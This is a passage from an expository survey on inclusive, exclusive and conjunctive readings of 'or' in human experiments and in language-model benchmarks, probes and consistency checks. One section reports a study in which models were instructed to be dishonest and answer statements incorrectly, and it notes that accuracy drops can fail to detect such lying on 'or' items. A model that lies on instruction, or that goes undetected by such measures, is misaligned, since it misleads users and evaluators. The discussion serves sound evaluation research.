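The share of people who inferred "not both" depends on the linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects an answer with an interpretation. Under what Jasbi and colleagues call the strong link, only "wrong" counts as evidence of the inference, while under the weak link any answer short of "right" does. With two answer options, both links give 38 percent. With five, the same answers give 6 percent under the strong link and 63 percent under the weak link. Each link has its defenders, and Jasbi and colleagues don't choose between them.

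Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should hold similar opinions. In the table, the share answering "wrong" is 32 points lower with five options than with two, and the share answering "right" is 25 points lower. Most people who say "wrong" in a two-option task, and many who say "right", would therefore probably choose a milder answer if they could. This suggests that many people hold neither a firmly inclusive nor a firmly exclusive reading of "or".

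The wording of the middle option also matters. With five options, 52 percent chose "kinda right" and only 1 percent chose "neither", so people apparently regard the sentence as right but flawed rather than as neither right nor wrong. Nakshbandi and colleagues gave language models "neither" as the third option for sentences with plural subjects. An equivalent test for "or" would need an option like "kinda right", or it could miss the judgment that humans make most often.

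People chose the in-between options even when the guess was strictly true or strictly false. With four options, 26 percent called "cat or dog" only "kinda right" for a card with just one of the animals, although the sentence is true on both the inclusive and the exclusive reading. When Bob guessed "a cat and a dog" for a card with only a cat, 46 percent said "wrong", 32 percent "kinda wrong" and 19 percent "kinda right".

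### A model of how people choose an answer

Waldon and Degen, in *Modeling Behavior in Truth Value Judgment Task Experiments* (2020), propose a quantitative linking hypothesis. They suggest that a participant in effect estimates how likely a cooperative speaker would be to use the sentence to describe the situation, and answers "right" if that likelihood is high enough.

The calculation has three steps. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and considers every situation $m$ in which $u$ is true:

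$$L(m \mid u) \propto t(u,m)\,P(m).$$

Here $t(u,m)$ is 1 if $u$ is literally true in $m$ and 0 if it isn't, and $P(m)$ is how probable the situation was beforehand. "Or" has its inclusive meaning at this step. Next comes a speaker who prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the actual situation:

$$S(u \mid m) \propto e^{\alpha\,(\ln L(m \mid u)\, -\, C(u))}.$$

$C(u)$ is the effort of producing the utterance, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker prefers the better utterances. The participant then answers "right" if $S(u \mid m)$ is at least some threshold $\theta$, and "wrong" otherwise. More answer options require more thresholds.

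Take the card with a cat and a dog. The game has six equally likely cards, three with one animal and three with two. Waldon and Degen consider five guesses for this card and give them equal costs. With $\alpha = 1$, the speaker's preferences are proportional to the literal listener's probabilities:

- "Cat and dog" is true of one card, so the listener gives that card probability 1.
- "Cat" is true of three cards, so this one gets 1/3, and the same goes for "dog".
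- "Cat or dog" is true of five cards, so this one gets 1/5.
- "Elephant" is false of this card, so it gets 0.

These add up to 28/15. The probability that the speaker says "cat or dog" is therefore

$$\frac{1/5}{28/15} = \frac{3}{28} \approx 0.11.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.54 for "cat and dog". For a card with only a cat, "cat or dog" gets 0.375, because the speaker has fewer true things to say. A person with a threshold of 0.15 would accept "cat or dog" when the card shows one animal and reject it when the card shows both. This looks like an exclusive reading of "or", even though the model uses only the inclusive meaning.

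The same person would accept "cat" for the card with both animals, which matches another result of the experiment. With two options, 38 percent of people called "cat or dog" wrong for such a card, but only 14 percent called "cat" wrong. It also gives some support to the worry about Noveck and colleagues' check, that people may reject "Q or R" and accept "Q" just because "Q or R" is a worse description.

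To explain why people disagree, Waldon and Degen let the threshold vary at random between judgments. Fitting the model to the two-option data gave an average threshold of 0.073 and an $\alpha$ of 1.22. With that $\alpha$, the probability of "cat or dog" for both animals is about 0.084, which is close enough to the average threshold that the model predicts many of both answers.

The model fits the data well, with an adjusted $R^2$ above 0.9 for each number of answer options. But Waldon and Degen fitted each group separately, with three adjustable values for two options and up to seven for five, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. They also had to add a speaker who sometimes says things that are only partly true. Without this speaker, "cat and dog" has probability 0 for a card with only a cat, so the model can't explain why anyone would call it "kinda right". The model also predicts too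 many "neither" answers, because it doesn't include the meanings of the labels.

Even so, the model suggests that people may answer "false" because they feel nobody would put it that way. They don't have to read "or" as exclusive, or even infer "not both" as a separate step. The Paris–Tokyo sentence is harder to model than Bob's guesses because it has no speaker and no fixed list of things someone could have said instead.

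### What the speaker meant and whether it was true

Truth judgments may be a poor guide to interpretation for another reason. In *What do or constructions 'say'?*, Fishman, Asherov and colleagues (2020) gave 80 Hebrew speakers stories in which it should matter only whether at least one of the options was true. In one story, men get a discount at a club if they arrive with at least one woman. Somebody hopes that Aaron got the discount, and a friend replies, "Don't worry. He came with Betty or Cathy."

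The experimenters first asked participants how many women Aaron came with, according to the friend, and 81.2 percent answered "one". The story alone didn't suggest this, since 92.5 percent answered "can't tell" when the friend said only that Aaron got the discount. The experimenters then revealed that Aaron came with both women and asked whether the friend's "or" statement was true. 46.2 percent said "true" and 51.2 percent said "false". At least a quarter of the participants must have understood the friend to mean one woman and still judged the statement true after learning there were two.

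Fishman and colleagues conclude that speakers never mean "or" inclusively. In their view, "or" only presents alternatives. The friend meant one woman, and people differ over whether two women are compatible with what he meant. *Discourse context cannot make 'or' inclusive (only experimental task can)* (2023) supports this view with a different task. Participants predicted how someone in the conversation would answer when asked how many of the two parts were true. Most predicted "exactly one", although the contexts favoured "at least one". Only the truth judgments were compatible with an inclusive reading.

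These results are compatible with Grice's account. On that account, people should mention an implicature when asked what the speaker meant, but some could fall back on the literal, inclusive content when asked whether the statement was true. Fishman and colleagues consider a related reply, that people are being charitable to the speaker. They ask why a reading that appears only when the listener is charitable should count as a reading at all. The experiments don't settle this question, but they do show that a "true" answer is weak evidence that the person originally understood "or" inclusively.

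Many tests of language models use true-or-false questions, which may be the worst way to find out what people understand by "or". Human answers to true-or-false questions are still the right comparison for deciding which answers such a test should accept. But finding out how a model understands "or" requires a second question about what the sentence conveys.

Truth judgments do help test the theory that "A or B" presents a set of possibilities. In *Does the inclusive disjunction really mean the conjunction of possibilities?*, Wang and Zheng (2021) told students in China that someone had drawn an unknown item at random from a set, such as a pack of cards. The students judged whether a description like "it is round or red" was true of the item. If "or" requires each combination (only round, only red, and both) to be possible, the description should not be true when every card in the pack is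 both round and red. But the 96 students judged it true about as often for such a pack as for one with all three combinations.

This result counts against the revised theory that Johnson-Laird and others defend and favours their older version, which agrees with classical logic about when "or" is true. It also suggests that both-true items aren't necessarily a problem. People don't assume that a round thing can't be red, so the students had little reason to think of "not both".

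### When people treat "or" as "and"

Some children between about three and eight accept "A or B" only when both parts are true. Raj Singh and colleagues reported in 2016 that English-speaking children were more likely to accept "The boy is holding the banana or the apple" when the boy held both fruits than when he held one, while adults do the opposite. Researchers disagree about whether these children understand "or" as "and" or answer that way because of how the experiment is set up.

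Singh and colleagues think some children really do take "A or B" to mean that both parts are true, and that this reading is an implicature that arises when a child doesn't consider the alternative "A and B". An adult compares "A or B" with "A", "B" and "A and B", and rules out "A and B". A child who doesn't think of "A and B" is left with "A" and "B", and ruling out both would contradict the sentence. The child instead compares the sentence with "only A" and "only B", and can rule out both without contradiction. Since at least one part is true, but not only A and not only B, both must be true.

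Uli Sauerland and Kazuko Yatsushiro suggest instead that children aren't sure whether the word means "or" or "and", and choose the stronger meaning where they can. Their account predicts more "and" answers with simple forms of "or" than with forms like "either … or". Neither their own data from German children nor an earlier study of French- and Japanese-speaking children showed this difference.

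A third view is that the task produces the "and" reading. Haiquan Huang and Stephen Crain noticed that the pictures in these experiments usually contained only the objects named in the sentence. If there are only pink and yellow balloons, "The penguin will choose a pink balloon or a yellow balloon" gives the child no information. When they added green balloons, the sentence became informative, and the Mandarin-speaking children who had answered as if "or" meant "and" switched to inclusive answers. Tal, Arnon and Ariel (2018), in *Children's task-related comprehension of or*, attribute children's inclusive answers to the task as well. They argue that children give these answers only when both options are true and someone asks for a truth judgment.

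Bleotu, Tieu and colleagues (2025), in *Children interpret some disjunctions conjunctively*, repeated the test with extra objects in Romanian, which has several forms of "or". With only two objects in the picture, children mostly gave inclusive answers for forms built on the ordinary word *sau*, but gave both "and" answers and inclusive ones for *fie … fie*. With two additional objects, the "and" answers for *fie … fie* became less common, but a considerable number remained. Bleotu and colleagues conclude that the conjunctive reading is genuine, though not the dominant one. The drop suggests that the task was responsible for some of the earlier "and" answers, and the remainder suggests that it wasn't responsible for all of them. (The adults in the two-object experiment were exclusive, including with *sau*. In the five-language study, adults had rejected only 20 percent of both-true guesses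 with that same word.)

Adults can behave like these children in some tasks. Marty and Nicolae found no adult with a conjunctive pattern in their guessing game, where it was natural for the speaker to be uncertain. They then used a different task, showing 103 English speakers a sentence such as "There is a cross or a triangle" above two cards, one visible and one covered and labelled "Better picture?". Participants chose the card that the sentence was meant to describe. "Or" is awkward in this task because someone describing a card would know what was on it.

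About 20 percent of the participants repeatedly chose the covered card when the visible one had only one of the two symbols, but usually chose the visible card when it had both. In a French version with 122 people, the figure was 18 percent. These adults readily inferred "not all" from "some", so a general inability to think of stronger words can't explain their answers. Marty and Nicolae propose that these participants made sense of an awkward sentence by reinterpreting it, perhaps as "Everything here is a cross or a triangle", which suggests that there are some of each.

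Among the English speakers, seven of the 21 people in the conjunctive group also chose the visible card when it had neither symbol, which no reading of "or" explains. The French speakers didn't do this, so it may have been an accident of a small sample. Still, the experiment is a reason not to dismiss the conjunctive reading when a model is given an awkward "or" sentence about known facts, since human adults also resort to that reading, at least in some tasks.

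### Which human answers should count?

The rate at which people accept "A or B" when both parts are true varies across studies and tasks. In the three early studies, it ranged from 50 percent for the cat and the frog to about 75 percent for the boy and the dog. In the five-language study, it was 25 to 40 percent for eight of the nine longer forms. The French students usually said yes to "Q or R" when it was a question, but accepted it far less often when they judged it as a conclusion. A claim that people read "or" exclusively or inclusively therefore needs to specify the task.

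The experiments can supply a distribution of answers for a particular wording, context and set of options. With two options, for example, 62 percent of the people judging Bob said "right" and 38 percent said "wrong". A model that always answers "wrong" to such items wouldn't reproduce that distribution, but neither does a single person. The model would be giving the same answer as a large minority of people, and it would resemble the 23 percent in Evans and Newstead's experiment who answered "false" every time.

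The existing figures don't directly apply to the Paris–Tokyo sentence. The participants judged pictures, stories and letters on a blackboard, often with a speaker who had a reason to be unsure. None of them judged a pair of unrelated facts they had known since school. Scott Paris's slides come closest, because they also paired unrelated things, a boy and a dog, and they drew the most "true" answers of the early studies. But the word "either" and the oddness of the Paris–Tokyo sentence could make people less likely to call it true. To get a human standard for such items, researchers would have to give people the same items, instructions and answer options that the models get.

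## How much of a benchmark score depends on the reading of "or"?

Inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" give different answers only when both parts of the sentence are true. So a consistent exclusive reader can lose at most the share of test items where both parts are true. Anyone who knows how the test was built can calculate that share without running a model.

### One item in twelve

Marks and Tegmark made 1,500 "or" statements by joining pairs of their simple statements about cities. They wanted half of the compounds to be true, and they wanted the truth of one part to carry no information about the truth of the other. If each part is independently true with probability $q$, both parts are false with probability $(1-q)^2$. For half of the compounds to be true, this has to equal 1/2, which gives

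$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.293.$$

They therefore drew more false statements about cities than true ones. The expected shares of the three kinds of item are:

- neither part true: $(1-q)^2 = 0.5$
- exactly one part true: $2q(1-q) = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$
- both parts true: $q^2 = \tfrac{3}{2} - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.086$

Out of 1,500 items, that makes about 750 with no true part, 621 with one and 129 with two. (The draws are random, so the actual number of both-true items could easily be ten higher or lower.)

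A model that knows all the geography but reads "or" exclusively misses only the items where both parts are true, so it scores 91.4 percent. If it reads "or" as "and", it misses the items where exactly one part is true and scores 58.6 percent.

The exclusive reader rejects every statement labelled false but accepts only 82.8 percent of those labelled true. The total score does not separate these two rates, so it makes the model look slightly unreliable on geography.

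People would probably lose marks too. In the five-language guessing game, participants rejected most of the longer forms of "or", including "either … or", 60 to 75 percent of the time when both parts were true. If people rejected the both-true city items at the same rate, a group that knew all the geography would average about 94 or 95 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because the rejection rate comes from a different task.

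A difference of up to 8.6 points can change a ranking. Suppose one model has accurate information about every city but treats "or" as exclusive, while another treats it as inclusive but gets one item in twenty wrong. If the first model loses the full 8.6 points, the second ranks higher with 95 percent, even though its information about the cities is less accurate.

The figure is 8.6 percent because the labels are balanced. If each part were true half the time, both parts would be true in a quarter of the items, and the exclusive reader would score only 75 percent. Longer sentences lower that reader's score slightly, because with three independent parts and balanced labels, two or more parts are true in 11 percent of items.

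Marks and Tegmark's own conclusions are fairly safe. They averaged each probe's accuracy over all the true/false datasets it wasn't trained on, of which there were at least nine. The "or" statements were one of these, so if the datasets count equally, an exclusive reading could lower the average by less than one point.

### Sets with almost no both-true items

Bürger and colleagues made 500 "or" statements on each of six topics. For five of the topics (cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals and inventors), they gave each subject one ending that was correct half the time and another that was always wrong, then shuffled the order of the two. For example, the statement that the Spanish word "carne" means "meat" or "seven" is true because it means "meat". The statement that the city of Korla is in Azerbaijan or Russia is false because Korla is in China.

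In these five sets, half the items have exactly one true part and half have none. An exclusive reader and an inclusive reader therefore both score 100 percent. A conjunctive reader calls every item false and scores 50 percent.

The statements about inventors may be a small exception, because they say where somebody lived, and people can live in more than one country, as Alexander Graham Bell did. Some items could therefore have two true parts by accident, or be labeled false when they are true on any reading of "or".

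Bürger and colleagues couldn't swap endings in the sixth topic, a mixture of scientific facts, so they joined independent statements, each with the same 0.293 probability of being true. One item pairs a true statement about the Earth's position among the planets with the false statement that the Milky Way is "a linear galaxy". Both parts should be true in about 43 of the 500 items.

The table gives the scores, in percent, for several ways of answering, assuming perfect knowledge of the simple facts.

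| Way of answering "or" items | City pairs, or the facts set | Each of the other five sets | Average of the six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exclusive | 91.4 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Conjunctive | 58.6 | 50 | 51.4 |
| Always "false" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tossing a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

So the exclusive reading, which is the one people usually worry about, hardly matters in this collection. The conjunctive reading matters enormously.

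Bürger and colleagues used the collection to test truth probes. They trained the probes on simple statements with and without "not", then tested them on statements with "and" and "or". Average accuracy on these new types was 75.1 percent for their own method, which also accounts for whether a sentence is negated. It was 70.2 percent for logistic regression (the standard recipe described earlier) and 69.7 percent for contrast-consistent search, which learns from pairs of opposite statements without labels. On unfamiliar topics with familiar sentence types, the same methods had scored 93.9, 94.5 and 82.3 percent.

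The reading of "or" can't explain much of that drop. Even if the average had consisted entirely of "or" items, a model that always read "or" as exclusive and made no other mistakes would have lost only 1.4 points. Sentence length may explain part of the drop. Bürger and colleagues found that the signal along their truth direction gets weaker as sentences get longer, and compound sentences are long. Their method includes a rough correction for length, which might be one reason it did better than the others.

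They also concluded that a single general truth direction separates true from false in "or" statements as well as in simple ones. Their data support this for "or" statements with exactly one true part. But only about 43 of the 3,000 "or" items could show whether the direction follows the inclusive or the exclusive reading, so the conclusion is compatible with either.

### Scores near 50 percent

Two studies from 2025 gave the same statements to models directly and asked for "True" or "False". Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested seven open models. With a neutral prompt, the models agreed with the answer key on these percentages of items:

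| Model | Simple statements | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 93.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 93.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 90.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 94.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 96.0 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 89.9 |

The table shows how misleading a single score for "or" can be, though the models in it are about two years old and current ones are far more capable.

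Llama-3.1-8B fell 47 points short of a perfect score on "or". An exclusive reading could account for 1.4 of those points. Missing knowledge can't account for many either, because the model judged 97 percent of the simple statements correctly.

The conjunctive reading fits much better. A perfect conjunctive reader would score 100 percent on "and" and 51.4 percent on "or", and Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.9 and 51.5. But other ways of answering fit the "or" score about equally well. A model would score 50 percent on "or" if it guessed, or if it answered "false" to every "or" sentence, perhaps because the sentences sound odd to anyone who knows the facts.

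*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares small models' scores on "or" statements to random guessing. The comparison fairly describes their overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models guessed. A model that reads "or" as "and" could get a similar score while almost never answering "true" on these sets, whereas a guesser would answer "true" about half the time. The share of "true" answers would distinguish the two.

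Measuring accuracy on "or" statements can also miss lying. Long and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told the models to be dishonest and to assess each statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the key fell from 93.1 to 24.7 percent on "and" statements, but barely changed on "or" statements, going from 53.1 to 53.7 percent. A researcher who measured lying by the drop in accuracy would find a lot of lying on "and" statements and none on "or" statements. Yet the model may have reversed its answers on "or" statements too, since a model that switches from always answering "false" to always answering "true" scores 50 percent both times.

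Fu and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B scored 91.43 percent on "or" across all six topics, where an exclusive reader would score 98.6 percent. Most of the model's errors must therefore have been on items that inclusive and exclusive readers answer in the same way. An exclusive reader would be expected to score 91.42 percent on the city pairs alone, but the match with the model's score is a coincidence because the two figures cover different sets of items.

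Fu and colleagues found that models with about 70 billion parameters handled "or" much better than those with 8 billion or fewer, and they suggest that the ability emerges with scale. But Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 84.8 percent, well above the 71.5 percent of Qwen2-72B, a model ten times its size. Something besides size must be involved, such as the training data or how a model responds when asked for a one-word verdict.

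Their main subject was quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Reducing Llama-3-70B from 16 bits to 2 lowered its score on "and" only from 97.0 to 93.7 percent, but lowered its score on "or" from 91.4 to 68.8 percent. If the original model's errors came from a settled convention about what "or" means, it would be surprising for rounding the parameters to cause so many more. The errors look more like signs of a fragile ability to evaluate "or" than of a different reading of it, although compression could conceivably make a model more likely to answer "false" to anything complicated.

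Fu and colleagues propose exclusive "or" as one of several new statement types for future tests, but some people would already read the "either … or" sentences in their existing tests as exclusive.

### Why probes did worse on "or" than on "and"

Bao and colleagues tested their probes on compounds from the collection just described, and the probes did worse on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. They made one change to the collection, replacing the pronouns in the "or" statements with full subjects, so that "it means 'seven'" became "the Spanish word 'carne' means 'seven'". This doesn't create any items in which both parts are true, so the exclusive reading can't explain the gap.

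The exclusive reading could have lowered the result only on the topic of scientific facts, which isn't one of the three with a noticeable gap.

Bao and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (ties count as half). AUROC depends only on how the probe orders the items, not on the cutoff between "true" and "false". If a probe lowered its scores for all "or" sentences by the same amount, its AUROC on those sentences wouldn't change.

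This limits what the ignorance inference can explain. The model encodes which part is true, so a true "or" statement is odd to say, and its activations may look less like those of a plain true statement. But the AUROC falls only if this effect is stronger on the true items than on the false ones. That's possible, since the false items should already have low scores, and oddness can't lower them much further.

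A processing failure would produce the gap more directly. Bao and colleagues point out that, to judge a compound, the model has to determine whether each part is true, interpret the connective and then combine the results. Suppose it completes only the first step, and the probe responds to whether the sentence contains a false claim. In the five sets, every "or" item contains at least one false claim, whether or not the whole sentence is true, while a true "and" item contains none. The probe would then be perfect on "and" and no better than chance on "or", without having learned anything about either connective. The real probes did better than chance on "or", so they behaved at most partly like this.

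The comparison between "and" and "or" is also slightly unfair because the "and" sets contain some especially easy items. Each part of an "and" statement is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so about 17 percent of the false statements have two false parts, which makes them especially easy to recognise as false. The equivalent for "or" would be true statements with two true parts, but the five sets contain none. A noisy probe could therefore do a little worse on "or" even if the model understood both connectives equally well.

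None of these explanations accounts for why the probes showed no comparable gap on the "or" statements about cities and inventors, which have the same construction. Something about the three topics must matter as well. They are the smallest in the collection, with 164 simple statements about animals, 186 about chemical symbols and 354 about Spanish words, compared with 406 to 1,496 for the others. Bao and colleagues trained their probes on all the simple statements together, so these topics may have had less influence on the probes. This could be a coincidence, since three topics picked at random from the six would be the three smallest 1 time in 20. Topic size also doesn't explain why "and" statements were less affected.

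### Checking a model against itself

Some tests check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other instead of comparing them to an answer key. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Llama-2-70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. These answers contradict each other, so a grader can tell that one is wrong without knowing anything about albatrosses.

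This particular check is safe from the ambiguity of "or". Cheng and colleagues, who draw on work by Ghosh and others, write the requirement as $p \oplus \neg p$, where $\oplus$ is the logician's exclusive "or", and spell it out as

$$(p \vee \neg p) \wedge \neg(\neg p \wedge p).$$

The formula specifies which "or" it uses, and both readings give the same result anyway because a statement and its negation can't both be true. The tester asks about the two statements separately, so the model never has to interpret the word. The same is true of a chain such as "a magpie is a bird", "a bird has wings" and "a magpie has wings". The ambiguity matters only when the tester asks the model a question containing "or".

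Suppose a tester asks for probabilities, and the model gives 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for "A and B". The rule for the inclusive "or" is

$$P(A \vee B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B),$$

which gives 0.8. The last term is there because the first two both count the case in which A and B are true. An exclusive reader leaves that case out altogether, so it has to subtract the term twice:

$$P(\text{exactly one}) = P(A) + P(B) - 2P(A \wedge B) = 0.5.$$

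A model that reads "or" as exclusive and answers 0.5 is coherent on that reading, but a tester who expects 0.8 records an error of 0.3. A model that reads "or" as "and" would answer 0.3, for an error of 0.5.

A cruder check requires only that "A or B" be at least as probable as A and at least as probable as B, so it doesn't need the question about "A and B". The exclusive reader in the example fails this check too, because it gives 0.5 to "A or B" and 0.6 to A. An exclusive reader will fail whenever the less likely event happens together with the other more than half the time. In the example, B has probability 0.5 and "A and B" has probability 0.3.

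Researchers sometimes express incoherence as a sure loss for anyone who bets at the stated odds. Suppose a ticket on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader buys tickets on "A or B" for 0.5 and "A and B" for 0.3, and sells tickets on A for 0.6 and B for 0.5. She takes in 1.1 and spends 0.8. If "A or B" also pays when both are true, the tickets she bought pay her exactly what she owes on the two she sold, so she keeps 0.3 whatever happens.

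But if the model's "or" meant "exactly one", that ticket pays nothing when both are true, and the trader is 1 short. This happens with probability 0.3, so her average profit is zero. The sure profit existed only because the ticket was priced under one reading of "or" and paid out under the other.

If a coherent model reads "or" as exclusive but is scored by the inclusive rule, its apparent error equals the probability it gives to "A and B". This error is zero for rival answers to one question, such as Malacca being in Malaysia or in Vietnam, and largest for facts the model is certain of. If a model gives probability 1 to both Paris being in France and Tokyo being in Japan, the "or" sentence should get 1 under the inclusive reading and 0 under the exclusive one. A consistency check made from well-known facts is therefore far more sensitive to the reading of "or" than one made from uncertain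 forecasts.

The tester can also use this pattern to recognise the exclusive reading. If the model reads "or" exclusively, its probability for "A or B" should fall short of the inclusive rule by the probability it gives to "A and B", and this should hold across pairs of statements. Ordinary incoherence would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Wording might also change the result. Most of Noveck's French students said yes to "Is there a Q or an R?" but rejected the corresponding statement. If models respond the same way, evaluators would find fewer apparent errors by asking "Will A or B happen?" than by asking how probable the statement "A or B" is, even though the logic is identical.

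Some systems also try to repair inconsistent answers. Cheng and colleagues describe one called BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash with others. If such a system applied the inclusive rule to a model that accepts both city facts but rejects the Paris–Tokyo sentence, it could flip either the "or" sentence to "true" or both city facts to "false". The solver weighs the beliefs, so it would normally flip one answer rather than two. But if the model rejected the "or" sentence with great confidence, the solver might instead flip the two city facts, even though they are true.

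The same choice arises when a model translates a problem into logical symbols and a separate program does the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues warn that a small mistake in translation can seriously affect the result. Given A and B as premises, the program will prove "A or B" if the model wrote $A \vee B$ and refute it if the model wrote $A \oplus B$. But the tester can read the formula to see which "or" the model used.

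## Do models that fail on "or" reason badly or read it differently?

If a model writes the sentence as a logical formula, the tester can see how it read "or". If it only answers "false", the tester has to infer the reading from which sentences it rejects and how its answers change with the wording. A model that judges both facts correctly but still gets the "or" sentence wrong may be reading "or" as exclusive or as "and". It may also be rejecting the sentence because nobody would say it, or it may be unable to combine the two facts.

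### Tests that separate the explanations

The table gives the errors that each explanation predicts when the tester scores answers by the inclusive reading.

| Test | Exclusive reading | Conjunctive reading | Objection to odd sentences | Failure to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort errors by number of true parts | only when both are true | only when exactly one is true | whenever at least one is true | any pattern |
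| Add "or both" | errors disappear | errors may disappear | errors remain | errors remain or grow |
| Define "or", or use a symbol | errors disappear | errors disappear | errors probably disappear | errors remain or shrink |
| Put "not" in front | errors disappear, if "not both" is only an inference | errors remain, if "or" simply means "and" | errors mostly disappear | errors remain or grow |
| Offer a middle answer | model picks it when both are true | no clear prediction | model picks it whenever at least one is true | no pattern |

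Before any of this, the tester should ask the model about each part of the sentence separately. The answers show gaps in the model's knowledge and which items count as both-true for that model. If a model answers that Tokyo is in China, for example, the Paris–Tokyo sentence has only one true part for that model.

Sorting the errors rules out a lot, but a model with a weak grasp of "or" could also happen to fail only when both parts are true. Rewording the sentence helps distinguish this from an exclusive reading. "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan, or both" removes an exclusive reader's objection, but only adds length for a model that struggles to combine facts. Since a model might say "true" merely on seeing the word "both" next to two true facts, the tester can also try "but not both". A model that understands the sentences will accept the "or both" version and reject the "but not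 both" version when both parts are true, and will accept either version when exactly one part is true.

If a model still makes errors when the prompt defines "or", for example with "count the sentence as true if at least one part is true", its reading of "or" is probably not the cause. If the errors disappear, the cause is less clear. The model may have read "or" differently, or it may reason poorly and have benefited from the explicit instruction. Replacing "or" with a symbol such as $\vee$ leaves the same ambiguity, and the model might silently translate the symbol back into "or".

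Negation can show whether a model infers "not both" or treats it as part of the fixed meaning of "or". English speakers usually read "or" as inclusive after "not". A model that does the same will reject "It is not the case that Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan", even if it also rejects the sentence without the negation. A model that always reads "or" as exclusive will accept the negated sentence. A model that calls everything false would also reject both sentences, so the tester also needs true negated sentences, in which both parts are false.

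The middle answer should be something like the "kinda right" that people favoured in Jasbi, Waldon and Degen's card game. Models should also be tested with more than one prompt, because their answers can change with the prompt. In the study of plural sentences by Nakshbandi and colleagues, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat answered "neither" to both sentences of a pair in 1 percent of scenarios with one prompt and 56 percent with another.

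Published studies each run some of these tests, but none seems to run all of them on one set of "or" sentences.

### Models that want both conditions met

Some models seem to treat "or" as "and". In *OrLog*, Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026) showed models a Wikipedia entry and a search query with several conditions, such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", and asked whether the entry fitted the query. When they read the answers, they found that models tended to reject suitable entries for "or" queries on the grounds that the entries didn't satisfy both conditions.

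Someone who read "or" as exclusive would have accepted those entries, because each met exactly one condition. The errors don't much resemble the human conjunctive reading either. The adults in Marty and Nicolae's card experiment may have read "or" as "and" because the sentence was awkward in its setting, but a request for museums in Paris or Amsterdam isn't awkward, and no sensible person expects one museum to be in both cities. So this looks like a failure of reasoning. But Hoveyda and colleagues don't say how often it happened or in which models, and the reason a model gives for an answer isn't always what produced it.

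The system that they built provides some indirect evidence. It asks the model only about single conditions and leaves the logic to a separate program. For each condition, it takes the scores $z$ that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" as the next word, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\pi = \frac{e^{z_{\text{True}}}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}} + e^{z_{\text{False}}}}.$$

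The program treats these numbers as probabilities and adds up the probabilities of the cases that satisfy the whole query. If a museum gets 0.9 for being in Paris and 0.05 for being in Amsterdam, its score for "Paris or Amsterdam" is $1 - (0.1 \times 0.95) = 0.905$, and its score for "Paris and Amsterdam" is 0.045.

Hoveyda and colleagues compared this system with asking the same model to judge the whole query. They measured how often a correct entry came first in the list, using two 2024 models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When the model was given descriptions of the entries, the system typically gained 2 percentage points or less on "and" queries. It gained the most on simple "or" queries. Since the same model judged the conditions both times, its knowledge of them can't explain the difference. A graded score ranks entries more finely than "true" or "false", but that should have helped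 with "and" queries too.

They also tried something close to the symbol test, by adding the separate conditions and the logical formula to the model's prompt. In the stronger of their two search set-ups, this lowered the share of queries with a correct entry ranked first from 26.3 to 24.1 percent when the model had descriptions of the entries, and raised it from 19.2 to 20.4 percent when it didn't. These figures combine all types of query, so they don't show whether the formula helped with "or" queries, as it should have if the models had merely misread the word. It could have improved those answers while making others worse.

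### Knowing the parts and missing the whole

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) is a multiple-choice test in which each option is a pair of answers. In one question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the model has to choose where he might go. The right option is "local events OR empty parks", because at least one part is plausible. In all the paper's examples, the right "or" option has exactly one plausible part and the wrong ones have none, so by the answer key, a model should choose the same option whether it reads "or" as inclusive or exclusive.

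Models still made many errors on the "or" items whose parts people had checked. Llama-3.1-8B got 62.2 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.2 percent and a preview of the newer Gemini 3 Flash 69.8 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent. All three did better on "and". They had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning in their replies.

To find out where the errors came from, Junias and Pacheco split the task up for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

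| Arrangement | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses among four whole options | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| The model learns which parts are plausible and judges whether the pair fits the connective | 69.2 | 51.6 |
| The model judges each part, and a program combines the judgments and chooses | 68.4 | 95.6 |

Junias and Pacheco attribute the difficulty of their benchmark to an interaction between judging parts, applying connectives and resisting tempting wrong options. For "or", most of the difficulty seems to come from applying the connective, since a program that combined the model's own judgments of the parts scored 95.6 percent.

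No reading of "or" seems to explain one error that Junias and Pacheco describe. Asked what happens when heat is applied to combustible materials, the model chose "melts into liquid OR burns without oxygen" over "ignites rapidly OR melts into liquid". According to the key, neither part of the chosen option is plausible, and no reading of "or" makes a statement true when both parts are false. Junias and Pacheco think the model was picking phrases related to fire instead of checking that one of them was plausible.

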